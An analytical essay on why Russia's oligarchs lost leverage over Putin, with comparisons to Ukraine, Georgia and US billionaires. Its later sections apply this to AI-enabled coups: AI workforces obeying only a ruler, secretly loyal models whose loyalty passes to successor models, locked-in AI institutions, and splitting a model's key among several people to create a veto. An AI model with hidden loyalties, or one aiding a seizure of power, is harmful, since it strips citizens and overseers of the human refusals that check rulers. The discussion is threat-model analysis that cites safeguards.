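Guriev and Sonin treat the ruler as someone the oligarchs appoint. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin drop this assumption and ask which members of a ruling group can keep each other in power when there are no rules. In their model, each member has some power, such as soldiers, money or votes. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest for good, and those who remain divide everything in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next.

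They call a ruling group self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the others. With two people of unequal power this is impossible, since the stronger simply expels the weaker. Three people can manage it. Suppose their powers are 3, 4 and 5:

- 3 and 4 together have 7 and could expel 5. But then 4 would expel 3, so 3 refuses.
- 3 and 5 could expel 4. But then 5 would expel 3, so 3 refuses.
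- 4 and 5 could expel 3. But then 5 would expel 4, so 4 refuses.

In this example, all three stay because the weaker member of any plot expects to be the next victim. A junta therefore need not shrink to one man as plotters remove each other, although the economist Gordon Tullock thought juntas tend to do so, according to a later article by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin.

Now raise the strongest man's power from 5 to 8. The other two still have 7 between them, so he can expel both and rule alone. The change is sudden: at 6 he still has to share power, at 7 he is level with the other two, and above 7 he needs nobody. He can also get there without growing any stronger, if the others become weaker:

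| Powers | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 6 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 alone |
| 2, 2, 5 | 5 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five |

The fifth row shows that being the strongest can be dangerous. The man with 10 is stronger than any two of the others combined, so none of them wants to be left in a group of three with him. The others have 12 together and can trust each other for the reasons above, so they expel him.

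In the last row the man with 20 is safe, even though the other four have 22 between them. If they removed him, the group in the row above would remain, and 3, 4 and 5 would expel 10. The man with 10 knows this and will not join. Acemoglu and his co-authors use these numbers to retell the struggle after Stalin's death. Without Stalin, the group was unstable, and Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin got rid of Beria, the strongest of those who remained.

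A president can therefore be secure without having more than half the power, provided that his strongest potential opponent has reason to fear the others. But the model also suggests that a rising president goes through a dangerous phase. Against three tycoons with powers of 3, 4 and 5, he falls if he has 10 and is safe if he has 13. Putin must have been in this range in 2000, and the tycoons did not try to stop him.

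Russia differed from the model in two ways. First, the model lets any people who would gain from acting together do so at once. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a group counts as a single player only if it has already solved its own problems of cooperation, and Russian big business had not. Second, in the model a person is either in the ruling group or loses everything, but Putin offered to let the tycoons keep their companies if they left politics. A tycoon with little political influence gave up almost nothing by accepting, and had no reason to risk his property for Gusinsky's television station.

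### What made the president stronger after 1999

The row with 2, 2 and 5 describes the first stage quite well, because the tycoons lost strength before Putin gained any. Most of their banks failed in 1998, and their two television channels were on opposite sides in 1999. Putin then won an election outright, whereas Yeltsin had needed support from everyone who offered it.

Putin also drew strength from prosecutors and police. According to the Moscow Times article, oligarchs in the 1990s "could ride roughshod over government institutions", while the central state is now the main force behind property seizures. Prosecutors under Yeltsin issued a warrant for Berezovsky's arrest in 1999 but dropped it within a week. Under Putin, both officials and tycoons could expect the president to side with the officials.

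In *Russian Patronal Politics Beyond Putin*, Hale (2017) describes Russia as a society in which personal connections dominate and people act together mainly because of individual rewards and punishments, so politics shifts when they change whom they coordinate around. On this view, Putin became powerful partly because everyone expected him to be. This helps explain how quickly the shift happened, but not why people came to expect it of him and kept expecting it. The most likely causes of that are the Chechen war and the December 1999 election results.

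### Oil money and taxes

Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $13 a barrel in 1998 and $28 in 2000. The government also changed its taxes to collect more of the money. It introduced a flat income tax of 13 percent in 2001 and a new tax on oil extraction in 2002. It charged the extraction tax by the ton at a rate tied to the world price, so companies could not avoid it as easily by selling oil cheaply to their own trading firms.

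Research on other countries supports the idea that such windfalls strengthen rulers. Egorov and Sonin cite Caselli and Tesei's finding that windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic. They also cite a model by Powell in which an autocrat pays off his opponents in bad times and tries to defeat them by force when money is plentiful. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that a ruler without oil needs a free press to learn which officials are failing, because he depends on a working economy. Oil lets a ruler do without that information, which is a reason to expect television to suffer.

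Oil money probably made Putin's victory over the tycoons last, but it does not explain how he first won it. Prosecutors arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, before either tax existed and after little more than a year of rising oil prices. By then the state no longer needed the tycoons' loans, so they had lost one means of pressure on it, but it was not yet rich. Expensive oil also strengthened the tycoons, above all the owners of Yukos, who used their friends in the Duma to hold oil taxes down.

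### Public hostility and the security services

The tycoons' bad reputation let Putin attack them without losing votes. Guriev and Sonin open their paper with Aristotle's remark that almost all tyrants won the people's favour by accusing the rich and prominent. Markus points out that public hostility also made honest, competitive elections risky for the tycoons, since a freely elected parliament might have taken back the privatised companies. They could hardly threaten to bring in democracy when they might lose more under it than they did under Putin.

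But Russians had disliked the bankers under Yeltsin too, and he had still given them government posts. Guriev and Sonin compare the Russian tycoons with the American "robber barons" of the late nineteenth century, whose unpopularity helped bring the Progressive movement to power. The Progressives passed strict antitrust laws but did not send the country's richest men to prison camps. Public anger makes rich men easier to attack, but other factors determine whether they face new laws or arrest.

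Under both Yeltsin and Putin, the president decided whether the security men, or siloviki, or the tycoons got their way. Yeltsin dismissed his own security chief, Korzhakov, when Korzhakov was in the way of the bankers' campaign. Under Putin, the siloviki were not yet dominant in 2000. Voloshin, who belonged to the Family, was Putin's chief of staff when Gusinsky and Berezovsky lost their channels, and he stayed in the post until Khodorkovsky's arrest. The siloviki are often blamed for the tycoons' fall, and they did gain a great deal from it. Sechin's Rosneft ended up with most of Yukos.

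Markus credits the siloviki with one kind of power that the tycoons lacked, because they can carry out Putin's orders or fail to. He argues that their business allies have undermined several of Putin's priorities, including arms contracts abroad and Gazprom's strategy in Europe. A ruler can replace the owner of an aluminium company fairly easily, but he needs the help of one security service to act against another.

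### The constitution and the tycoons' quarrels

The 1993 constitution gave Yeltsin and Putin the same powers, so it cannot by itself explain why they treated the tycoons differently. But it did make a tycoon's defeat more complete once a president had decided on it, because neither parliament nor the prime minister had the independent authority to protect him. Because the constitution concentrated power in the presidency, the Family needed to fill only that post in 1999 to decide who would run the country, and it had nothing left to bargain with once it had done so.

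Markus puts most weight on the tycoons' inability to act together. He argues that in a country with so many rich and well-connected men, no one acting alone can put lasting pressure on the Kremlin, and these men were rivals for the same favours. Such rivalry continued after the old tycoons, and he lists four competing groups in the 2010s: Putin's friends, Sechin's allies in the FSB, a group around the defence minister Sergei Shoigu, and one around Gazprom and Medvedev.

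He also considers moving money abroad, a form of leverage that needs no cooperation. If enough owners do it, the country loses investment, jobs and tax revenue. Rich Russians had prepared for this by buying residence permits, mostly in Britain, Portugal, the United States and Austria. But the prospect of losing their capital did not deter Putin. One oligarch Markus quotes thought the Kremlin knew that seizing Bashneft would frighten investors and did it anyway to send a message: "Behave yourself."

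The oligarchs' threat to leave was weak because their mines and refineries stayed in Russia and earned just as much for the next owner. Those who left also could no longer object from inside the country, as some might have done. A 2025 opinion article in The Moscow Times argued that only business owners could now lead the opposition to Putin, because the West did not want them and their life's work was in Russia. But the state can take the business of the first owner who speaks up.

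Rivalry explains the tycoons' failure to resist better than it explains their loss of influence. They were bitter rivals before 1996 and again from 1997, yet Yeltsin's ministers could not ignore them.

### Were they ever kingmakers?

Perhaps the tycoons never had control. Berezovsky probably did not choose Putin, the seven bankers owned far less of the economy than he boasted, and a single minister had kept him out of Gazprom.

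This is mostly right about appointments, but it leaves out television. NTV lowered Unity's vote share by almost nine percentage points where people could watch it, and hostile coverage after the Svyazinvest auction helped wreck Chubais's team. Two tycoons could seriously damage a politician, though they could not tell him what to do. The rest had much less influence than their reputation suggested. Most of the men who later obeyed Putin had therefore never controlled him, but they did lose the chance to play one politician off against another.

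### Ukraine

Ukraine's tycoons grew rich much as Russia's did, from gas trading, cheap privatisations and banks, but they kept their influence for about twenty years longer. They owned most of the big television channels and had blocs of deputies in parliament, the Rada. Markus names two advantages they had that Russian tycoons might have envied. Until 2005, President Leonid Kuchma acted as a fairly impartial arbiter among them. After the Orange Revolution, the mass protests of 2004 that overturned a rigged presidential election, they controlled the Rada.

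Ukraine's tycoons were as divided as Russia's, but their divisions helped them, which weakens the idea that rivalry ruined the Russians. The Ukrainians were split into regional groups based in Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Kyiv. In 2004 the steel magnate Rinat Akhmetov backed the government's candidate, Viktor Yanukovych, while the confectionery manufacturer Petro Poroshenko put his television channel behind Viktor Yushchenko. Whoever won, some tycoons would be on the other side, and the president could lose the next election.

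Public hostility also looks less important. Ukrainians resented the privatisations too, and after the revolution the new government took back the steelworks Kryvorizhstal, which Akhmetov and Kuchma's son-in-law had bought for about $800 million in 2004. It resold the plant to Mittal Steel for $4.8 billion in 2005. The two men kept their other businesses and their political influence. Russia never held a similarly open second auction for a company from the loans-for-shares scheme.

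Ukraine had no large oil exports, so its presidents never had a windfall that freed them from the tycoons. This supports the oil explanation, although Ukraine also differed from Russia in other ways, above all in its close elections. There is some support for the constitutional explanation too. A compromise during the Orange Revolution moved power from the president to parliament, and from 2006 the two often worked against each other. But Kuchma had held strong formal powers as president, and the tycoons had influence under him too. Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010 and had the Constitutional Court restore the older presidential powers that year, and his relatives and associates began to take over businesses. In February 2014, after months of protests, many of his own party's deputies deserted him in parliament and he fled.

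Volodymyr Zelensky's presidency is the closest Ukrainian parallel to Putin's first years. Zelensky was a comedian whose television series appeared on a channel owned by the banker Ihor Kolomoisky. In 2019 he won 73 percent of the vote, and his new party took 254 of the 450 seats in the Rada, the first single-party majority since independence. The next year he signed a law that stopped Kolomoisky from recovering the bank the state had taken from him. He signed a law against oligarchs in 2021, and after Russia invaded, Akhmetov handed his broadcasting licences to the state. In September 2023 a Kyiv court ordered Kolomoisky's detention on fraud charges, though he has denied wrongdoing.

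Ukraine had the same kind of tycoons, with the same quarrels and bad reputation, before and after 2019. The main change was that the president gained a parliamentary majority of his own, and later the war put television news under state coordination. This is the best evidence for the arithmetic of 3, 4 and 8. But Kolomoisky faced charges that a court could test, and Zelensky still had to win the next election to keep power.

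### Georgia

Bidzina Ivanishvili solved the commitment problem by backing himself instead of another politician. He made his fortune in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s, returned to Georgia, and in 2012 founded a party, Georgian Dream, that defeated President Mikheil Saakashvili's governing party. Forbes put his wealth at $6.4 billion, about two fifths of Georgia's GDP that year, a share no Russian tycoon has come close to. Markus cites Ivanishvili as an example of how one man can change a small country alone, while Russia's rich would have to cooperate.

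A large fortune was not enough on its own to defeat a president. Badri Patarkatsishvili, Berezovsky's old partner, was also a Georgian billionaire and owned Imedi, the country's most popular opposition channel. In November 2007 riot police stormed its studios during protests against Saakashvili, and two months later Patarkatsishvili won only 7 percent in a presidential election. Saakashvili was still strong then, but by 2012 voters had tired of him, and a film of guards abusing prisoners came out shortly before the vote. As in Ukraine, a tycoon's chances depended a good deal on how popular the president was.

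Ivanishvili's success is evidence that public hostility does not doom every very rich man in politics. But he had made his money abroad, so Georgians could not blame him for profiting from the privatisation of their factories.

Ivanishvili was Georgia's prime minister for only a year. He held no government office after resigning in 2013, but most observers think he went on running the country. The politicians he promoted tried to become independent. Giorgi Margvelashvili, whom he chose as president, fell out with him within months, and two later prime ministers left after disagreements with him or his party. None of them took control of the government from him, because he controlled the party whose deputies kept it in office. Berezovsky had also helped create a party, Unity, but its deputies owed their seats to Putin and had no reason to listen to anyone else.

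## Whether patrons of a ruler who controls advanced AI would lose their leverage

Putin needed many people to break the oligarchs, including prosecutors to open the cases, bailiffs to seize the shares, and managers to keep the oil flowing afterwards. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might need far fewer. His wealthy backers would keep some leverage only if he still needed something from them and they could still refuse to provide it.

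The published work on AI and seizures of power deals mainly with how one could happen and how to prevent it. It contains little about the rich people who might help pay for one, so most of the claims about patrons below are inferences from what happened in Russia.

### How an AI-enabled coup would work

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group who use advanced AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the danger in AI-Enabled Coups, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They note that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, special forces refused to storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

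Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

1. A leader replaces officials, soldiers or company staff with AI systems that obey only him. A human official might refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, but these systems would do neither.
2. Someone who builds an AI system secretly makes it loyal to himself. Other people then install it in ministries or weapons, believing it to be neutral. If AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
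3. A small group keeps the most capable systems for itself. It uses them to plan, persuade, break into computer networks or design weapons, while everyone else has weaker systems.

These could lead to a military coup, a private force strong enough to defeat the state, or an elected leader gradually removing the limits on his power.

### A head of state and the head of an AI company

A president commands the army, the police and, in many countries, the prosecutors. But in the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI. Before a seizure of power, the owner of such a company could therefore be the president's most valuable patron, as Berezovsky was when he controlled ORT. He could even have more leverage than Berezovsky, because he could secretly make the systems he supplied loyal to himself.

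A patron who owned an AI model would have much less leverage once the president had a copy. A model is a file of numbers that can run on any suitable computers. When Gazprom took over NTV in 2001, Kiselyov and many of his journalists left, so Gazprom got the studios without many of the people who had made the channel popular. A seized model would do the same work for its new owner as for the old one, unless it had a hidden loyalty. The president would still need engineers to improve it, but fewer as AI took over more of the engineering.

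Unlike a president, the head of an AI company controls the AI but has no army, police or legal authority. His patrons would be investors, suppliers of chips and electricity, and politicians who kept regulators and prosecutors away from him, a kind of protection Russians in the 1990s called krysha. He would depend on more people than a president would, and for longer. Shareholders or directors could dismiss him, and the state could arrest him until he could defend himself. Even Prigozhin, who had his own soldiers, needed the state's money and ammunition.

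If the company head succeeded, he would control a state, and his patrons would be in much the same position as a president's patrons. He and the president could also seize power together, each acting as the other's patron. The stronger would then expel the weaker, as in the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. The president would be safe from the company head once he had a copy of the AI with no hidden loyalties. The company head would be safe from the president only if the army's AI systems secretly obeyed him. Both would therefore have a strong reason to move first.

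### What AI can replace so far

Nobody could carry out such a coup with AI alone in 2026. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. No existing system comes close to this in physical work.

Officials are the easiest to replace, since most of them read and write documents and make decisions, and AI systems can already do parts of this work. Police officers and soldiers are much harder to replace. Drones do a great deal of the killing in Ukraine, but people still build, launch and repair them, and soldiers still hold the ground.

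However, a ruler might not need to replace everyone. If AI did the work of censors, informers and tax inspectors, he could rely on fewer armed men and pay them better. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough to keep a regime stable for a very long time.

The ruler's AI would also have to obey him. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people knew less about controlling advanced AI systems than about controlling other people, and developers still have not solved the problem. If the ruler lost control of his AI, his patrons would probably be no safer than he was.

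### What patrons could supply

The table lists what wealthy backers could offer and whether it would still give them leverage after the seizure. The answers are inferences that assume AI can do most of the work of running a state.

| Contribution | Would a head of state still need it? | Would a company head still need it? | Could the patron still refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No, he can collect taxes | Only until he controls a state's budget | Only money he has not yet paid |
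| Media | Very little | Very little | No, the ruler can take over the channel |
| Political cover | Mainly abroad | Mainly abroad, once he controls the state | At home, no; abroad, perhaps |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Not if the power stations are on the ruler's territory |
| Compute already installed | Yes | Yes | Not if the data centres are on his territory |
| New chips | Yes, after a few years | Yes, after a few years | Yes, if the patron controls production abroad |

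Of the things patrons offer, money would lose its value to the ruler first. Putin no longer needed the tycoons' loans by 2000. A company head would need investors for longer because data centres are extremely expensive, but the investors couldn't take back one he had already built with their money.

Favourable media coverage also matters mostly before a ruler seizes power. NTV was worth taking over because it influenced the 1999 vote, but a ruler who no longer depended on elections would have less to fear from a hostile channel and could close it anyway. If the journalists left, AI could write and present the programmes.

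Patrons can give a ruler political cover, such as endorsements, votes in parliament and protection from investigators. Once he controlled the investigators, he would need that cover only in dealing with foreign governments, and few patrons have much influence over those.

A ruler who depends on AI would need more energy and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) after seizing power than before. But power stations, like oil fields, can't be moved abroad. A patron who owned data centres in the ruler's country would be in the same position as Khodorkovsky, who couldn't stop the state from taking Yukos.

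### Why patrons could lose more than Russia's tycoons did

Putin still depended on the siloviki, the security and law-enforcement officials, to carry out his orders, and Markus argues that this gave them some influence even after the tycoons had lost theirs. If AI systems did the siloviki's work, nobody below the ruler would have this kind of influence, and a patron who had lost his own could no longer turn to a general or a prosecutor for protection.

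The Russian state also needed private owners, and it has struggled to find buyers for seized companies such as Strukov's gold producer. A state whose AI systems could run a gold mine wouldn't need a buyer. Prokopenko thinks Putin has handed companies to new owners in the hope that they would defend the regime, and a ruler with loyal AI enforcers would have less reason to do that. In Russia, new owners replaced those who lost their companies, but under such a ruler there might be no private owners.

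AI would also make it harder for patrons to act together. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with complete military and economic dominance could easily watch anyone who might threaten it, and could produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents. They were writing about how long such an institution could last, so applying their argument to wealthy backers is an inference. Seventeen tycoons were able to sign a letter supporting Gusinsky in June 2000 because they could talk to each other before the Kremlin knew about it. Patrons under constant surveillance would find that difficult.

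Patrons also might not regain their leverage when the ruler dies. Russia's tycoons owed much of their influence to the weakness of Yeltsin, who was ill. Finnveden and colleagues write that ageing and death have ended or changed regimes in the past, and argue that AI institutions could keep pursuing a fixed set of goals long after the people who chose them were gone. A ruler could then leave instructions to his AI systems, and nobody would need to seek the support of the rich when he died.

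There is a good argument on the other side. If AI made the country vastly richer, the ruler could leave his backers their old incomes at little cost. Suppose they receive 20 out of every 100 units of national income, and AI then raises the total to 1,000:

- Cost of their income before: 20 ÷ 100 = 20 percent
- Cost of their income after: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 percent

A ruler who wanted a reputation for rewarding loyalty might gladly pay 2 percent. Putin kept his promise of immunity to Yeltsin partly because it required almost no sacrifice. But the patron would be living on an allowance that the ruler could stop at any time, and he could not change anything the ruler did. Even if he kept his income, he would probably lose his companies, because an independent company could give someone else the means to challenge the ruler.

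### Chips from abroad and rival AI systems

A patron's best remaining asset might be control over chips. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that depend on Dutch machines, so a ruler elsewhere could not simply seize the supply. Russia's tycoons had no similar protection, because their mines, refineries and television stations were inside Russia.

Chips keep working for years after delivery, however, and a few made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the ruler starts with as much compute as the rest of the world combined, gets no new chips, and loses a tenth of his stock to failures every year. The rest of the world doubles its compute annually. After five years:

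- The ruler has 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of what he started with.
- The rest of the world has 2⁵ = 32 times what it started with.
- His share compared with theirs is 0.59 ÷ 32, or about 2 percent.

Withholding chips would put much more pressure on a ruler who wants to compete with foreign powers than on an isolated one. A ruler needs a roughly fixed amount of computing power to keep down his own population, and 59 percent of a large stock might be plenty. To compete with foreign powers, he needs to keep up with their computing power.

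Patrons would rarely decide whether to withhold AI chips from the ruler. Foreign governments control exports, and they could make a deal with him that left his patrons out. Western sanctions after 2022 hurt Russian owners but gave them no influence over Putin.

Patrons might also own AI systems themselves. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a set of six essays, Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) argue that technology billionaires such as Musk, Bezos, Thiel and Zuckerberg have unprecedented influence over states through their control of cloud computing, satellites and other infrastructure. A government that runs its offices on one company's computers, or its army's communications on one man's satellites, depends on the owner more than Russia's government ever depended on the seven bankers, because the owner can cut off the service at once.

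But the owner's staff and data centres are usually in a country where the ruler can reach them. The argument is also about today's states, whose leaders generally obey their courts. After seizing power, a ruler would have strong reason to stop anyone else from running systems as capable as his own, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to do so. A patron whose AI was strong enough to resist the ruler would be a rival, and the two would have to fight or make a deal.

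Several such rivals could keep each other in check, as the three men with powers of 3, 4 and 5 do in the coalition model. This would be the patrons' best hope, because competing rulers have to bid for supporters, as Ukrainian politicians did before 2019. But AI could end such a balance very quickly. Building an army strong enough to defeat every rival takes years, and the others can see it happening. A company might gain a comparable advantage from one new model that its rivals did not know about.

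### Control agreed beforehand

Before giving their support, patrons could demand a veto through shares, board seats or a company charter. ORT's charter gave Berezovsky this kind of protection, but it was worthless a few months after the Kremlin used prosecutors against him.

A technical veto would not depend on a court. Engineers can encrypt an AI model and divide the key among several people, so that nobody can start the system alone. Suppose five patrons hold parts of the key:

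- If any three parts are enough to unlock the model, the ruler needs only three of the five. To stop him, three patrons must refuse together.
- If all five parts are necessary, any one patron can stop him. But the ruler then loses the system if one patron dies or demands too high a price, so he is unlikely to accept the arrangement.

In the first version, patrons would struggle to act together, as the tycoons did. The second gives each patron leverage, at least until the ruler gets a copy that is already running or trains a replacement. In both versions he could also threaten the people who hold the key. Gusinsky signed away his company under that kind of pressure, and a jailed patron would probably give up a password too. Only patrons living abroad, beyond the reach of the ruler's police, could refuse for long.

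Davidson and colleagues recommend other safeguards, meant to protect the public rather than patrons. Developers should build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, outsiders should check the systems for hidden loyalties, and no small group should have sole access to the most capable ones. These safeguards would protect rich backers better than a private veto because they would make it harder for the ruler to seize power, but a patron who insisted on them would have to give up on a coup.

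### Could AI make a ruler keep his promises?

The Russian tycoons had no way to make Putin honour the 2000 bargain. AI might provide a way to enforce a similar bargain between a ruler and wealthy backers.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years. The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and many copies to prevent loss, and AI systems would do all its work. When a new situation came up, it could restart copies of the original systems, whose values had not had a chance to change, and ask them to decide. It could also take a majority vote among many systems to cancel out random errors. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar plan, in which leaders write a constitution, give an AGI the goal of enforcing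 it, and then give it the power to do so.

Although neither source proposes it, a ruler and his patrons could use the same method on a much smaller scale. Their constitution might say that the patrons keep their companies and the ruler keeps his office.

A party to an agreement of this kind may use AI to evade it. *Law-Following AI 3*, one of a series of posts on making AI obey the law, gives the example of two AI companies, X and Y, that agree to share their future profits if both take certain safety measures. X worries that Y's AI will set up a second AI that earns money outside the company and sends it straight to Y's shareholders, leaving Y with no profits to share. X also fears that Y's AI will corrupt the courts. In the 1990s, Russian oil companies similarly moved profits into separate trading firms, out of reach of minority shareholders.

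The post suggests that the two companies agree on several rules:

- All their advanced AI systems must follow the law.
- A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, may examine the systems and how the companies build them.
- The companies must tell the systems that the agreement binds them.
- Neither side may use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both have equal access to it.
- Where the wording is unclear, the stricter reading applies.

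The author expects such an agreement to have gaps but to be much more credible than one without these rules. *Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea to states, whose AI agents would follow government instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

*Law-Following AI 3* also cites Ukraine as a warning. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances, which Russia broke. A patron who gave his support first and relied on the ruler's word afterwards would be making a similar exchange.

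Patrons who relied on an AI system to enforce their agreement with the ruler would have to be certain that it had no hidden loyalty to him, and he would probably employ the engineers who built it. Outside inspectors could help, but only if they examined the version he actually used.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI enforcing a promise against the ruler must be able to defeat whatever he can use against it, including his other AI systems. A ruler who accepted this would no longer fully control advanced AI in his own country. He might agree while he was weak and needed supporters, as in Myerson's model of rulers who limit themselves to win loyalty, but he would have no reason to agree once he was strong. So the patrons would need to have the enforcing system working and armed before he seized power.

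A ruler might also gain from making promises he can't break. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that when nobody can make enforceable promises, the parties waste resources on arms races and other preparations for conflict, and miss agreements that would benefit them all. The argument is about conflicts among powerful AI systems and among states. It applies less well to a ruler and his patrons, because AI would make it easy for him to watch them and they would have few ways to fight back.

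Binding promises could also worsen relations among rivals. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of some resource. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the successors together demand 120 percent and neither can back down. Rulers who each promised the same oil fields to their own backers could end up in a war that none of them could call off.

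A promise enforced by AI might preserve patrons' leverage more completely than the other options, but it is also the least likely to be available to them. It requires reliable AI, honest inspection and a ruler who agrees to give up power before he has gained it. The ruler's dependence on foreign chips might give patrons some leverage without any of these conditions, though it may last only a few years.

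### American billionaires since 2025

Russia's tycoons can now be compared with living patrons. At Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk sat behind the president's children and in front of many of his cabinet nominees. All four led or owned large stakes in companies that develop AI.

Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen argue in *The Disposable Oligarchs* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that alliances between businessmen and a ruler endanger the businessmen as well as democracy. In their account, economic power is the most important counterweight to a ruler who is still consolidating his power, so people with independent fortunes become targets even if they have supported him. According to a summary by ZHAW, the Swiss university where Hartwell works, the article finds the same pattern in Saudi Arabia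 and Turkey, where businessmen have faced detention, forced sales and fines of billions of dollars.

The history only partly supports the article's argument. The article lists Potanin with Berezovsky and Gusinsky among the men whom Putin investigated and, in many cases, stripped of their assets. But Potanin kept Norilsk Nickel, and most of the obedient tycoons did very well before 2022. An American billionaire could reasonably conclude from this that obeying a ruler is profitable for about twenty years.

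In *Why America's Oligarchs May Regret Their Obedience*, a 2025 essay for The Atlantic, Edel warns that an authoritarian president could pick off the billionaires one by one, as Putin did. Edel, who grew up in Russia, notes that America differs in having a more diverse economy, a functioning electoral system and much older institutions. But she goes too far in claiming that the Russian oligarchs' support for the war shielded them from Western sanctions, since most of those who met Putin on the day of the invasion later came under sanctions.

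In January 2025, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller noted that rich Americans had long bought influence quietly, but men like Musk now put themselves at the centre of campaigns. He suggested that this visibility could also make them more vulnerable politically. Russia's bankers made the same mistake when they boasted to the Financial Times in 1996.

### The break between Musk and Trump

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led the administration's effort to cut government spending. He left at the end of May 2025. In early June he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill and claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell about 14 percent in a day.

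Musk answered that his rocket company, SpaceX, would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that the government could not do without most of them.

Musk had a kind of leverage that Berezovsky lacked, because the government needed his rockets and could not quickly get them elsewhere. That leverage protected his companies, but he couldn't use it to change Trump's policy, and the bill became law on 4 July. He acted alone, and Bezos, who owns a rival rocket company, stood to gain from his fall.

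Prosecutors did not arrest Elon Musk, and no state company took over SpaceX. American law is much of the reason his case differed from Berezovsky's in 2000.

### Where American law differs

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and federal judges hold office for life. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. No Russian court has stopped Putin from taking a company of that importance.

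American presidents still have many ways to hurt a business. They influence mergers, tariffs and public contracts, and under the Defense Production Act of 1950 they can require companies to put government orders first. Edel notes that the attorney general is a presidential nominee, like Russia's prosecutor general. Rozsa (2026), in *Trump's billionaire pals are learning the same lesson Putin learned*, quotes Hartwell and Olsen on "lawfare", the use of prosecutions to punish opponents, which they think has grown over two decades and surged under Trump. They also list the businessmen he attacked in his first term over news coverage, including Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. They still describe the United States as a democracy, though one in decline.

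The Atlantic's *The Fear Economy* (2025) compares Trump's treatment of business with Putin's meeting with the tycoons in July 2000. The comparison is better for the pressure on individual companies than for their legal position, because a Russian owner who lost the president's favour had no independent court to turn to, while an American owner can sue the government and sometimes win.

American billionaires are safer than Russia's oligarchs mainly because people in public office can refuse the president. Judges rule against him, officials obey the judges, and prosecutors sometimes resign over improper orders. An AI workforce loyal only to the president, the first danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, would remove most of those people. Hartwell and Olsen do not discuss AI, so this connection is an inference. If it is right, the owners of AI companies have more to lose than other rich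 Americans, because they could sell the president the systems that make their legal protection worthless.
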